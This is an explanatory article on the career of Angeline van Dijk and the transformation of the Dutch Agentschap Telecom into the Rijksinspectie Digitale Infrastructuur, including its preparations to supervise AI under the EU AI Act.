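# Angeline van Dijk's career, from Agentschap Telecom to Inspector-General of the RDI

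## Her career before 2019 and the agency she took over

Angeline van Dijk is a Dutch civil servant and the Inspector-General of the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), in English the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. The RDI is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and supervises telecom networks, radio spectrum, electronic equipment and the cybersecurity of companies whose failure would disrupt the country. Van Dijk has led it since 1 August 2019. The agency was then called Agentschap Telecom, and she was its Director-Chief Inspector (directeur-hoofdinspecteur). Its name and her title both changed on 1 January 2023.

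Her post matters for artificial intelligence because the European Union's 2024 AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities, and the Dutch plans give the RDI a large role in that work. In its biography of Van Dijk, the RDI mentions her part in "developing supervision on cloud services and algorithms". The speaker page *Angeline van Dijk* of the ONE Conference, a cybersecurity conference in The Hague, adds that the RDI chaired a Dutch working group on supervising algorithms and a European working group of AI authorities.

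### Earlier posts

Little is public about her career before 2019. The RDI biography says in a single sentence that she was managing director at Zorg van de Zaak and held "leadership positions" at large public bodies, including Rijkswaterstaat and the Dienst Justitiële Inrichtingen (DJI). It gives no years, and no exact posts for the two public bodies. The list may not be chronological, and the wording leaves open whether she also worked for other public bodies.

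The three organisations have little to do with telecoms. Employers hire Zorg van de Zaak, an occupational-health company, to reduce sick leave and help ill employees return to work. Rijkswaterstaat is the government organisation that builds and maintains the national roads, the main waterways and much of the country's flood defences. In its *Annual Report 2018*, Rijkswaterstaat included chapters on mobility, water management and what it called a major construction challenge.

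DJI runs the prisons. DJI (2019) reported that in 2018 its staff handed out more than 80,000 sandwiches a day, drove 11 million kilometres for transport and support, and had linen for 11,000 beds to wash. The average adult prisoner stayed 110 days, and a place in a prison or remand centre cost €249 a day. A "leadership position" there could be any of many jobs, since DJI (2024) listed three divisions, plus several directorates and national services, under a head office in The Hague.

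Van Dijk signs the forewords to the RDI's annual reports, *Jaarbericht 2023* and *Jaarbericht 2024*, as "mr. Angeline van Dijk". In Dutch, "mr." is short for *meester*, the title of someone with a university degree in law, whether or not they have practised as a lawyer. The published record therefore suggests a law graduate who had managed public services and a health company. It shows no background in radio engineering or computing, but it covers her earlier career in a single sentence, so the absence may mean little.

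Statistics Netherlands (CBS) lists Van Dijk as Director-Chief Inspector "per 1 augustus 2019" in *Verslag kennismakingsgesprek Agentschap Telecom* (2022), its largely redacted record of an introductory meeting in August 2022. The page *RDI* on Wat doet de boer, an unofficial website with figures on government bodies, puts her in the post from January 2019. A January start is hard to reconcile with Agentschap Telecom's supervision plan for the year, *Jaarplan Toezicht 2019*, which has a foreword by John Derksen as acting chief inspector. The state secretary for economic affairs sent that plan to parliament on 4 February 2019, in a letter that the Tweede Kamer (2019) filed under *Frequentiebeleid*. Derksen may have written the foreword some weeks earlier, so it does not quite rule out January. But the August date is much better supported, because the CBS record gives an exact day and comes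 from a meeting that Van Dijk attended.

### What Agentschap Telecom did in 2019

A good part of Agentschap Telecom's work fell outside telecommunications. In its plan for 2019, the agency illustrated its field with questions a citizen might ask, such as whether they can always reach the emergency number 112, whether the antenna on the corner is safe, and whether they are really getting a kilo of apples or 15 litres of petrol. It sorted the work behind such questions into four domains.

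Telecommunications was the domain closest to the agency's name. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so the state licenses many uses of the radio spectrum and checks that licensees keep to the terms. For 2019 the agency planned a protocol for measuring mobile coverage, checks on whether digital radio stations were rolling out as their licences required, and joint action with police and prosecutors against illegal transmitters. The domain also covered equipment, because a badly made lamp or solar installation can interfere with radio reception too.

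The second domain was cables and pipes. The agency supervised the "excavation chain", from network operators to digging firms whose mistakes can cut off a street's gas or internet. It expected the energy transition to bring far more digging, as companies removed gas pipes and laid electricity cables. Safe digging became a priority for 2020 too, according to a 2019 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Another domain covered measuring instruments, from shop scales and petrol pumps to smart energy meters, and the hallmarking of precious metals.

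The remaining domain, digital resilience and trust, was the most relevant to the agency's future direction. It covered electronic signatures and identities, and the cybersecurity of energy suppliers, internet infrastructure and digital services under the Wbni, the Dutch law on the security of network and information systems. In this domain the agency used what it called system supervision, in which inspectors look mainly at whether a company controls its own risks and less at whether each component passes a test.

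The agency also had the more unusual task of supervising the Space Activities Act. A decree in the Staatscourant (2022), the government gazette, replaced the agency's old name in the rules assigning that task.

Agentschap Telecom acknowledged that its supervisory capacity was limited. It chose its inspections by risk and accepted that some risk would remain, which could include serious incidents. It also expected 5G, the next generation of mobile networks, to complicate supervision. One 5G network can serve both a self-driving vehicle and someone watching a video, though the vehicle needs a faster and more reliable connection. The agency therefore expected to have to reorganise its supervision around many more parties than the phone companies.

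### Executor and supervisor

The agency both carried out policy and supervised others. It granted licences to use frequencies and checked whether licensees obeyed the rules. The state secretary described this double role to parliament in an April 2020 letter presenting the agency's report on 2019 (Tweede Kamer file *Frequentiebeleid*, 2020).

An official who helped to grant a licence may be slow to find fault with the licensee. Government instructions on state inspectorates, the *Aanwijzingen inzake de rijksinspecties* in the Staatscourant (2015), therefore require a separation between licensing and supervision. An inspector who had a substantial part in granting a licence should not later supervise its holder.

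A decree that Van Dijk signed in Groningen on 27 July 2020, the *Besluit ondermandaat, volmacht en machtiging Agentschap Telecom* in the Staatscourant (2020), shows how the agency separated licensing from supervision. One main department, Spectrum Management, dealt with licences, and another, Supervision, had units including market surveillance, digital resilience, measuring instruments and sanctions. The heads of both could commit up to €50,000 at a time on their own authority. Van Dijk kept the right to handle any individual matter herself, so the separation did not apply at her level.

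The decree also required officials to sign decisions in the name of the minister or state secretary, with the words "namens deze" ("on behalf of") above their own signature. Legally, much of what the agency decided was the minister's decision.

### A state inspectorate under a minister

That formula follows from the agency's legal position. Agentschap Telecom was a state inspectorate (*rijksinspectie*), one of ten organisations to which the 2015 instructions applied. Prime Minister Mark Rutte adopted the instructions in September of that year, and they took effect on 1 January 2016. They define a state inspectorate as a service under a minister with a legal task of supervising how others carry out or obey the law. The government defines supervision as gathering information on whether something meets the requirements, forming a judgment, and intervening if necessary.

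The other common form of Dutch regulator is the *zelfstandig bestuursorgaan*, or independent administrative body. It is not part of a ministry and does not take orders from a minister. The minister is accountable for it only within the minister's own legal powers, so parliament has less control over it. The government may choose this form because of international obligations, or because the state itself takes part in the market to be supervised. The instructions name the data protection authority, now the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), as an example. The AP later became the RDI's main counterpart in the Dutch plans for AI supervision.

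Ministerial responsibility for a state inspectorate has no such limit. Agentschap Telecom had the status of an "agency", with its own financial administration, but this did not change the minister's responsibility. A list in the Tweede Kamer's *Frequentiebeleid* (2019) records that parliament's committee for economic affairs put its questions about the agency's 2018 report to the state secretary, who answered them on 19 June 2019. The head of the agency was not separately accountable to parliament.

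Yet Agentschap Telecom called itself an independent supervisor in the same year. This was true in a narrower sense. Under the 2015 instructions, an inspectorate sits directly below the secretary-general, the ministry's highest official, not under the departments that write policy. Its head draws up the work programme, which the minister must approve and send to parliament. The head can also take findings straight to the minister without anyone's consent, including the secretary-general's. When a report calls for a ministerial response, the inspectorate can delay publication for at most six weeks, and the report's findings and judgments remain the inspectorate's own.

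These arrangements protect inspectors' conclusions, so the agency Van Dijk took over could tell a minister unwelcome things. They protect its money and priorities much less, since a minister must sign the work programme.

### Market surveillance and the AI Act

The agency's supervision of equipment was the closest of its 2019 tasks to what the AI Act requires of national authorities. Most products under EU safety rules go on sale without prior approval from a government body. The manufacturer assesses whether the product meets the requirements, sometimes with an outside testing body, compiles the technical documentation and applies the CE mark. The market surveillance authority then selects products to check, requests their documentation and tests samples. If a product falls short, the authority can order the company to repair the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it from buyers.

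In 2019 Agentschap Telecom planned investigations of this kind into online shops and the warehouses that ship their goods, professional LED lighting, and solar panel installations, and was developing a method to detect suspect products automatically. The system's weakness is the volume of products it has to deal with. Five years later the RDI, other market surveillance authorities and customs were pressing the minister for a joint approach to cheap imports that break European rules, as Van Dijk wrote in the *Jaarbericht 2024*.

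The AI Act applies this product-safety model to software, and it sorts AI systems by the harm they could do:

- **Prohibited practices.** Some uses are illegal outright, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment of people, or systems that manipulate people into harming themselves.
- **High-risk AI systems.** A system can fall into this category in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under listed EU laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts or radio equipment. Or it may serve a listed purpose in a sensitive field, for example selecting job applicants, assessing students or helping to run critical infrastructure. The second route has exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task.
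- **Systems with transparency duties.** A chatbot's users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine, and makers of deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial.
- **Everything else.** Spam filters and most video games, for instance, face hardly any new obligations.

General-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT, come under separate rules, which the European Commission enforces.

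Most of the law's requirements concern high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and documentation, make human oversight possible, and achieve a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers assess many of these systems themselves, so a great deal depends on later checks by the market surveillance authority. The authority must work independently and impartially. It can demand documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code.

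Some of this was already familiar to the agency, which checked radio equipment under European product law and assessed how energy companies controlled their digital risks. Speaking about cybersecurity, Van Dijk told the trade magazine Computable (2023) that her inspectors could compel any company under supervision to let them look "under the bonnet", which she valued far more than judging a firm on paper.

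## Leading Agentschap Telecom and turning it into the RDI, 2019 to 2023

Five months after Van Dijk arrived, Agentschap Telecom began working from its *Jaarplan Toezicht 2020*, a supervision plan with a foreword she signed. In the plan, she described the agency as moving from a "classic" view of its task towards supervising quality, and "van arbiter naar facilitator" (from arbiter to facilitator). She wrote that it would spot problems early and put them on the agenda, but still step in firmly when the public interest required it.

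The reason was largely technical. An older device does what its hardware allows, so inspectors can test it against a fixed norm. Software can change after the sale, through an update or a new setting. The rules for it are mostly open norms, which set a goal and let the company choose the method. The agency concluded that it would achieve the most by working with others and by checking how companies control their own risks. As examples of what could go wrong, Van Dijk cited the nationwide failure of the emergency number 112 and the hacking of security cameras, both in 2019.

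A year later, her main example was the pandemic. She wrote in the foreword to Agentschap Telecom's plan for 2021, *Op weg naar een veilige en weerbare digitale infrastructuur*, that the networks had coped with mass home working. She argued that digital infrastructure had become part of every economic sector, so the agency's work now affected all of them. She called this a great responsibility that the agency wanted to take on.

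Her foreword to the annual report on 2020 is more concrete. In it, she lists new tasks and asks lawmakers to make the coming rules and powers fit together. Her foreword to the report on 2021 is mostly a summary, though it repeats the call for cooperation across sectors. Forewords are statements of intent, and staff may have helped to draft them, but they show which direction she was willing to endorse.

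### The 2020 review

Dutch rules require a review of a government agency at least every five years. Agentschap Telecom's previous review dated from 2013, so the next, published in May 2020, was late. In *Doorlichting Agentschap Telecom*, Noordink, Kroos and de Vries (2020) examined what the agency had done with the 2013 recommendations and whether its funding model would last. They interviewed Van Dijk, but most of their figures stop in 2018, so the review describes the agency she inherited more than her work there.

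The reviewers were fairly positive about governance. The ministry's secretary-general commissioned the supervision, the deputy secretary-general acted as the agency's owner, and the policy departments commissioned the executive work, such as licensing. The reviewers found no case in which policy and supervision had mixed improperly, but they found that the ministry wanted more discussion about measuring instruments, a task the agency had taken over in 2016. They also noted that other ministries had begun giving the agency work without coordinating with one another.

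The agency's record on efficiency was more mixed. The share of its products and services that covered their own costs rose from 61% in 2016 to 84% in 2020. Quality was harder to judge because the agency had surveyed its customers only once since 2013, although the earlier review had called for more frequent surveys, and some of its internal quarterly reports for 2019 were half empty. Its yearly accounts to the ministry listed hours, costs and activities but contained little about results, so readers could not tell from them whether its supervision had worked.

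The finding on funding mattered most for the years that followed. The agency drew up its draft budget in May of the preceding year and could not include work without agreed funding. It learned in November at the earliest whether a new task would be funded. It could hardly advance the money itself, because its reserve was capped at 5% of expected turnover. It therefore started recruiting late, in a market short of technical staff, moved experienced people from their regular work to the new task, and filled the gap with temporary workers. Noordink and colleagues warned of delays, interrupted work and too little build-up of knowledge, and advised the ministry and the agency to look for ways to settle funding earlier.

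In 2020, Agentschap Telecom's spending on external staff nearly doubled, from €3.3 million to €6.1 million, while the permanent organisation grew only from 335 to 344.5 full-time posts, according to its report *Verbinding, vertrouwen, vooruitgang* (2021). The agency attributed part of its higher wage bill to new tasks that needed very specialised people. The number of posts grew more in later years, and Computable (2023) reported about 430 by the end of 2023, on the way to 470.

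### New tasks and the laws behind them

When Van Dijk arrived, the Wbni, the Dutch cybersecurity law, already required cloud providers to take measures against incidents and report serious ones. But the European directive behind the law prescribed reactive supervision, in which the supervisor acts only after a sign that something is wrong. From late 2019 the agency argued for active supervision, partly as chair of a European working group of supervisors. It reasoned that vital companies increasingly depended on the cloud and that preventive measures take time to put in place.

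At the end of 2020 the European Commission proposed active supervision of cloud services. Agentschap Telecom wrote that the Commission had adopted its position, but this is the agency's own interpretation, and the Commission had also evaluated the old directive. Inspectors had to work with the existing Dutch law until there was a new one. The agency's report on 2021, *Veiligheid in tijden van verandering*, describes an attack that flooded a cloud service with traffic and left care workers unable to open electronic patient records for several hours. The possible danger to life made this a serious incident under European rules, and the agency opened an inspection. The cloud providers it inspected that year repaired the faults it found. The Wbni's duties also applied to 22 electricity producers from June 2021.

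On 5 December 2019, the Dutch government published a decree, the *Besluit veiligheid en integriteit telecommunicatie*, that set extra-high requirements for suppliers in the critical parts of telecom networks. A ministerial regulation was to add security measures for mobile operators. The agency had to check that the operators complied. In 2021, after media reports, it opened two investigations into whether outsiders had access to data in telecom companies' networks.

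In 2021 the agency took over supervision of the electrical, mechanical and chemical safety of radio equipment from the NVWA, the Dutch food and product safety authority. Almost anything with a wireless connection counts as radio equipment, so the safety problems in the first year involved products as varied as a virtual-reality headset, a smart meat thermometer and a sex toy. The outcomes ranged from a rewritten manual to a product recall.

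Cybersecurity was the larger extension, and it took longer. The EU was adding digital security to its Radio Equipment Directive, the law behind the CE mark on radio equipment. The agency had commissioned research on consumer devices and proposed eight minimum requirements in the European talks. In her foreword to the report on 2020, Van Dijk wrote that the CE mark would cover digital security "from this year". But a year later the agency said it would enforce the rules from 1 August 2024, and in her 2023 interview with Computable Van Dijk said that they were not yet officially in force.

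In the meantime the agency built a laboratory, where it tested connected devices for flaws such as weak passwords and missing software updates. Depending on the results, it would talk to the company, but it could not yet enforce the new requirements.

Certification came from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which lets a manufacturer or service provider obtain a European certificate that a product, service or process is digitally secure. Participation was voluntary at first, though the Commission could later make certain schemes compulsory. Each country needed a national authority, and in 2019 the agency was asked to prepare for the role. It first expected to start in 2021, then during 2022, once a Dutch implementing law was in force. In that role it would admit the bodies that issue certificates, approve certificates at the highest security level in advance, and supervise the system.

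The work also raised political questions. In March 2021 France proposed requiring cloud providers seeking a certificate to show that their data were immune to non-European law. The Netherlands wanted politicians to settle that question before technical experts wrote the requirement into a scheme, because it affected the Dutch cloud market and relations with countries outside the EU.

The agency's clearest gain in power was in hallmarking, one of the least digital parts of its work. Since 1 July 2020, a new law, the Waarborgwet, has allowed it to impose its own sanctions on sellers of gold, silver and platinum. For instance, it can order a jeweller to stop selling unmarked gold and demand money if the jeweller continues. The public prosecutor previously held this power.

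### The change of name

By 2022 the name "Agentschap Telecom" described only part of the agency's work. The minister of economic affairs announced the new name, RDI, that November, and Van Dijk presented it at a meeting in Amersfoort. Computable quoted her as saying that digitalisation helped the economy but also brought new vulnerabilities that could put public interests under pressure.

On 14 December 2022 the minister, Micky Adriaansens, signed two decrees. One, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Besluit van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat van 14 december* (2022), replaced the agency's name in its founding decree and in the rules on who may sign for the minister. It also changed Van Dijk's title in those rules to Inspector-General. It listed five directorates: Infrastructure; Equipment; Digital Resilience; governance, legal affairs and communication; and staff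 and resources.

In the other decree, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2022) put the new name into the supervision rules for each law. In the explanatory note, the ministry gives two reasons for the change. Digital infrastructure had grown to include much more than telecommunications, for example cloud services and safe data storage, and the agency's work had shifted towards supervision, which the name ought to reflect. The ministry adds that the organisation remained a state inspectorate.

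Both decrees took effect on 1 January 2023. They added no field to the RDI's supervision and removed one, the postal law for the Caribbean Netherlands, which the competition authority ACM already supervised. Computable had reported the new name together with two new tasks, cybersecurity certification and the supervision of digital identity providers such as DigiD, the login for government services, but neither came from the renaming. The rules under the Dutch law implementing the Cybersecurity Act already named Agentschap Telecom as supervisor, so the decree only had to update the name. The digital identity task depended on the Wet digitale overheid (digital government act), which was still a bill when the RDI drew up its plan for 2023.

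The internal organisation also changed. Several of the old rules had assigned supervision to a Supervision department, separate from the one that dealt with frequency licences. The new rules assigned it to the Infrastructure, Equipment and Digital Resilience directorates. According to the RDI's first annual plan, *Staan voor een veilige en weerbare digitale infrastructuur* (2023), the Infrastructure directorate also distributes radio frequencies and grants the rights to use them. Licensing and supervision of the spectrum therefore came under one directorate. The government's instructions for state inspectorates require different officials to do the two jobs, which is still possible within a single directorate.

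### The "maatschappelijk regisseur"

In 2023 Van Dijk told Computable that Agentschap Telecom had traditionally concentrated on compliance and enforcement, while the RDI was more of a "maatschappelijk regisseur", roughly a coordinator on society's behalf. It worked across all sectors, and she called it the "oliemannetje" of the supervisors, the one who keeps things running smoothly between them. She somewhat overstated the contrast with the old agency, since she had announced the move from arbiter to facilitator three years before the name changed.

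Much of the role involved working closely with companies. The RDI preferred to visit them and explain early what the law would require. It also ran pilots with manufacturers in its laboratory, testing new products against upcoming rules. Van Dijk admitted that not everyone liked having the regulator so close at first, but she thought the industry came to see the benefits. She called this approach "co-creation". The RDI also used its contact with companies to decide where to look, and a company that never reported an incident, or reported them all the time, could expect a visit.

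When talking failed, the RDI could require an audit, give a binding instruction, impose a fine, or order a company to end a breach under threat of a penalty. Van Dijk wanted to avoid the heaviest of these. She said the RDI did sometimes impose measures but preferred not to publicize them, so the public did not always read about them. "We don't want to harm companies unnecessarily," she said.

There is a reasonable case for this, because the RDI depends on companies to report incidents, and a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to say less. But competitors learn nothing from a penalty that is kept quiet, the company's customers cannot protect themselves, and outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator is being patient or timid.

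The agency's handling of solar panels shows the drawback of this approach. Some installations interfered badly with C2000, the radio network of the police, fire and ambulance services. In its report on 2020, Agentschap Telecom wrote that it had started a case against a manufacturer, which had to fix the equipment already in use or pay fines, and that it had told other European supervisors. It did not name the manufacturer, so owners could not tell from the report whether their own panels were involved. In the same report, it did name SIDN, the organisation behind the .nl internet domain, and cited SIDN's friendly newsletter as a sign that the agency's approach worked. This is weak evidence, because the agency supervises SIDN.

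The digging sector offers a better test, because the agency tried cooperation there first. The companies that lay cables and pipes had asked to reduce damage on their own initiative, and the agency supported them with information and checks. By mid-2021, the agency and the sector's consultative body agreed that the sector would miss its deadline. Agentschap Telecom then announced stricter supervision for 2022, aimed at the largest clients and at the instructions that digging crews receive. Cooperation had not been enough for the whole sector, though it could work well with a willing company. At the contractor Allinq, a joint programme of training, checks at the trench and an app for reporting damage cut incidents by up to 40% for house connections outside the cities.

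Another risk of closeness is that an inspector who has helped a manufacturer prepare a product for new rules may later have to judge that product. Van Dijk did not discuss this in the interview. The agency also did not have close relations with every part of industry. In 2019 a parliamentary motion about its strained relationship with broadcasters led the radio sector, the ministry and the agency to hold talks, under an outside chair, on subjects such as access to licences.

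The RDI did plan some publicity. Since mid-2022 mobile operators have had to offer at least 8 megabits per second across 98% of each municipality's area, excluding protected nature areas, and in its plan for 2023 the RDI promised to measure this in every region and publish the results. In the same plan it wrote that offering solutions in advance works better than correcting afterwards, but it gave no figures to support this. The agency also published few figures on enforcement. The table of legal statistics for 2020 includes the numbers of objections, appeals and freedom-of-information requests, but not sanctions. The 2020 review had already found little reporting on results. Van Dijk's preference for quiet persuasion may have been right, but the agency had published little evidence for it.

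### Independence secured by law

In her foreword to the 2023 plan, Van Dijk also wrote that it was "of the very greatest importance" that the RDI could work independently, with a legal guarantee that gave it enough room to make choices and offer advice. The renaming had not provided such a guarantee, and the existing protection for state inspectorates came from the prime minister's instructions of 2015, which are not an act of parliament.

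Adriaansens sent the plan to parliament on 11 April 2023. In her covering letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023), she wrote that the new name does justice to the organisation's broader and changed field of work, and went through the year's priorities, from frequency auctions to quantum technology. She did not mention a legal guarantee of independence, so the letter gave Van Dijk no commitment on it. This was not a refusal, because a minister would not normally settle such a question in a covering letter.

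Her request concerned the RDI's freedom within government, not its independence from the companies it supervises, with which she wanted more contact. A statute could protect the RDI from a minister who disliked its advice, but it would do less to keep inspectors independent of a manufacturer they had worked with for months.

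## How AI supervision entered the agency's work, 2020 to 2024

Agentschap Telecom began working on AI because the companies it supervised were starting to use it. It studied AI in the telecom sector in 2020, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In 2021 it also researched the risks of AI for cybersecurity and the energy transition. In its report on 2021, Agentschap Telecom described AI as part of services it already supervised, not as a separate field.

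The agency's inspectors had already examined an AI application in 2021. It was used in trust services, the field that includes electronic signatures. They assessed it under the eIDAS regulation, the EU law on electronic identification and trust services, and found it adequate. They did not need an AI law, because the existing law already required the service to be reliable. However, this method only covered AI in services that the agency already supervised, which excluded software that ranks job applicants, for example.

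The Commission's proposal would change that. It suited the agency because it relied on the CE mark, which the agency had long enforced for radio equipment. The agency prepared by contributing to technical standards for AI and building knowledge and contacts. In 2021 the WRR, the Dutch government's scientific advisory council, warned that AI could disrupt society. The agency wrote that supervisors had to translate such risks into concrete inspections.

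### The two working groups

From 2020 the agency also worked on AI with supervisors in other countries. It chaired a European working group. According to Computable, the group worked with the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to study how governments could develop laws and supervision to make AI trustworthy. The agency itself describes a more modest role, in which members exchanged experience, discussed ENISA's research, and talked with the Commission about how the proposed law would work for the inspectors who had to enforce it. In these talks, the supervisors could point out practical problems while the law was still a draft.

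The Dutch working group met under the Inspectieraad, the council in which the state inspectorates cooperate. Agentschap Telecom chaired this group too. The group had 20 member supervisory organisations in 2021 and more than 20 by 2024. They probably included most of the supervisors that the group later proposed should help enforce the AI Act, such as the inspectorates for education, labour, health care and justice. At first the members mainly shared knowledge about supervising AI. Their most important product was the advice on the AI Act, which took more than a year of workshops and meetings.

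The agency held both chairs, though Van Dijk may not have run the meetings herself. Two of her colleagues appear in the programme of a Paris expert meeting, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025). John Derksen, the acting chief inspector before her arrival, spoke there as deputy inspector-general, and Huub Janssen chaired a discussion on how authorities could organise their work. Janssen is almost certainly the "Huub Jansen" of the RDI who discussed responsible AI use in a podcast by the national cybersecurity centre, reproduced in LangTurbo's *#5 Verantwoord omgaan met AI*.

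### The UNESCO agreement

On 5 October 2023 the RDI, the European Commission and UNESCO launched a joint project in The Hague to find out how countries should organise AI supervision to comply with both the AI Act and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Commission paid for it from its Technical Support Instrument, which helps member states carry out reforms.

The RDI set out its division of work with UNESCO in *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023). UNESCO would survey existing supervision in Europe and elsewhere, write case studies and organise training. The RDI would put UNESCO in touch with authorities in other EU countries, comment on drafts and help arrange meetings. Van Dijk said the cooperation helped her organisation "enormously" as a supervisor of AI. In her view, UNESCO's framework balanced technological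 opportunities with human rights safeguards and with security, energy and climate objectives.

The project ran from December 2023 to December 2025. More than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended training in person, according to the European Commission's summary, *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*. The three case studies covered an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, a chatbot for public bodies, and the labelling of AI-generated material. UNESCO produced a training toolkit, a map of the steps needed to comply with the AI Act, and a board game about AI supervision called *Red Flag Rising*. The project also contributed to a new global network of AI supervisory authorities.

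Of the participants who gave feedback, 97% said the training met their needs and expectations. This does not show whether participants later became better at finding faults in AI systems. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply during the project, so there was little enforcement to measure.

### The AI lab

Later in October 2023, Van Dijk told Computable that the RDI would soon open an AI lab. There, the RDI, companies and other supervisors would examine how algorithms work and how to build in safety levels. She compared it to the laboratory where the RDI tested connected devices with manufacturers, which she said European colleagues sometimes enviously called the only one of its kind in Europe. She wanted the RDI to build up expertise before it had to enforce the new law.

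The lab took longer to open than "soon" suggests. In February 2024 the RDI was still planning steps to make it operational. The RDI described the lab as operational in its *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, which it sent to parliament sometime between August and early November 2024. By then the lab was called the AI Safety & Security lab.

The lab's early work was mainly about security. It wrote guidance with the national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) for organisations that use AI systems based on general-purpose models, and investigated how chatbots such as ChatGPT can leak data. In its annual report for 2024, *Een veranderende digitale wereld vraagt om samenwerking*, the RDI concluded that the standard implementation of ChatGPT was vulnerable. It also said it worked closely with the NCSC and the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, to identify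 risks. The RDI's annual report for 2025, *Toekomstgericht toezicht in een wereld onder spanning*, also has a section on the lab.

The device laboratory had a simpler job than the AI lab. In 2024 it tested products such as electric car chargers and smart door locks, and many did not yet meet the security requirements then in preparation. Common faults were insecure communication and weak passwords. It is fairly easy to test whether a lock accepts a weak password, but harder to establish that a chatbot will not leak data, because users can phrase a request in countless ways and the model may answer differently each time. The device laboratory's experience was therefore more useful to the AI lab for working with manufacturers than for testing.

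### Her statements on AI in 2023

Computable interviewed Van Dijk shortly before the parliamentary elections of November 2023 and asked what she would advise politicians. She called for a debate on the advantages and disadvantages of AI, based on scenarios. These should cover safety requirements, effects on the labour market, which models to use and how, and ways to keep the Netherlands from missing out on AI's benefits. She wanted the government to free up money to research these questions, for example through the RDI's future lab.

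She also said that the United States was far ahead of Europe in hardware, knowledge and private investment, while the EU led in restrictive AI policy. She clearly saw falling behind as a risk too, though she did not call for weaker rules.

Van Dijk named risks to safety, jobs and the country's economic position, and in her UNESCO statement she added human rights, energy and the climate. She later warned of "uncontrolled application of AI" in her foreword to the 2024 annual report. In context, this refers to people and companies using AI without adequate safeguards, since she listed it beside uncontrolled imports of digital products. In the interview, the UNESCO statement and her forewords to the 2024 plan and report, she did not mention AI systems escaping human control or people using AI to develop biological weapons. These omissions are weak evidence of her personal views, because she was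 speaking as the head of an inspectorate for products and networks.

### AI in the plan for 2024

The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat told parliament that the RDI had started preparing for the AI Act in 2023. The preparations covered supervision under the new law, the use of AI in sectors the RDI already supervised, and whether inspectors could use AI in their own work.

The RDI made AI one of the five themes in its plan for 2024, *Netwerksamenwerking voor een betrouwbare digitale infrastructuur*. The others were cooperation with other supervisors, digital resilience, the combined digital and energy transition, and safe and reliable digital infrastructure. The RDI wrote of "unknown unknowns" because society did not yet know enough about AI's opportunities and threats, or how they would differ between sectors.

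The RDI planned to develop the Dutch system of AI supervision with the AP, coordinate with supervisors elsewhere in Europe, work on technical standards and set up the lab. The standards mattered because many of the AI Act's requirements are open norms, and a technical standard can specify what a manufacturer should measure and document. By helping to write the standards, the RDI could influence what its inspectors would later check.

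### The joint advice on AI supervision

In 2023 ministers asked the RDI and the AP for joint advice on who should enforce the AI Act in the Netherlands. They chose the RDI because it chaired the Dutch working group, and the AP because it already coordinated the supervision of algorithms. Van Dijk and the AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, signed the *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023) on 7 November 2023. A second advisory document followed on 16 May 2024. Van Dijk and the AP's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, signed the final one, the *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), on 7 November 2024.

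In the first advice they left the main question open. AI in products that already needed a CE mark could stay with the existing market surveillance authorities. For high-risk uses in fields such as education, employment and policing, the government could either give each field to the nearest existing inspectorate or appoint one broad authority for most of them. In the second advice they chose the broad authority, the AP. Taken together, the second and third advices proposed this division:

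| Area | Proposed market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| AI in products already under CE rules | The existing authority for each product, for example the NVWA for toys, the health inspectorate IGJ for medical devices and the RDI for radio equipment |
| Critical infrastructure | Mostly the RDI for digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity, and the transport inspectorate ILT for road traffic and water |
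| Credit scoring, and pricing of health and life insurance | The financial supervisors AFM and DNB for financial services, possibly the AP for other cases |
| Biometrics, education, employment, public benefits, emergency calls, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections | The AP |
| Prohibited practices | The AP, with the AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions |
| Transparency duties | The AP, with the AFM and DNB for financial institutions |

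The main argument for the AP was that a market surveillance authority has to deal with the whole chain, from the developer of an AI system to its user. An education inspector knows how schools use a system, but the company that built it may be outside the education sector and sell to other sectors too. Each sector inspectorate would have needed new powers, AI specialists and knowledge of fundamental rights in general, at considerable cost. For law enforcement, migration and the courts, the AI Act itself pointed to the data protection authority or a body that met similar conditions.

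The AP and RDI gave an example of how difficult this choice can be. In it, nearly every secondary school uses the same AI system to assess pupils, and the system turns out to discriminate. The AP could make the producer recall and repair it and restrict its use in the meantime. Schools would then suddenly have to assess pupils without it. The AP would therefore need to coordinate with the education inspectorate before acting, although each makes its own decisions. The AP and RDI asked for a legal basis for cooperation agreements and for sharing information about incidents, risks and investigations, because the AI Act gave the sector inspectorates little to rely on.

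The RDI would supervise fewer of the new high-risk fields than the AP, but it would have an important role in coordinating the authorities for CE-marked products. It would lend them specialist knowledge and deal with AI systems that did not fit within one authority's field. For example, the labour inspectorate supervises machines for professional use and the NVWA supervises food, so it was unclear who should act if faulty AI in a factory machine made food unsafe. The RDI would also handle applications from testing bodies that wanted to assess AI outside the existing product categories.

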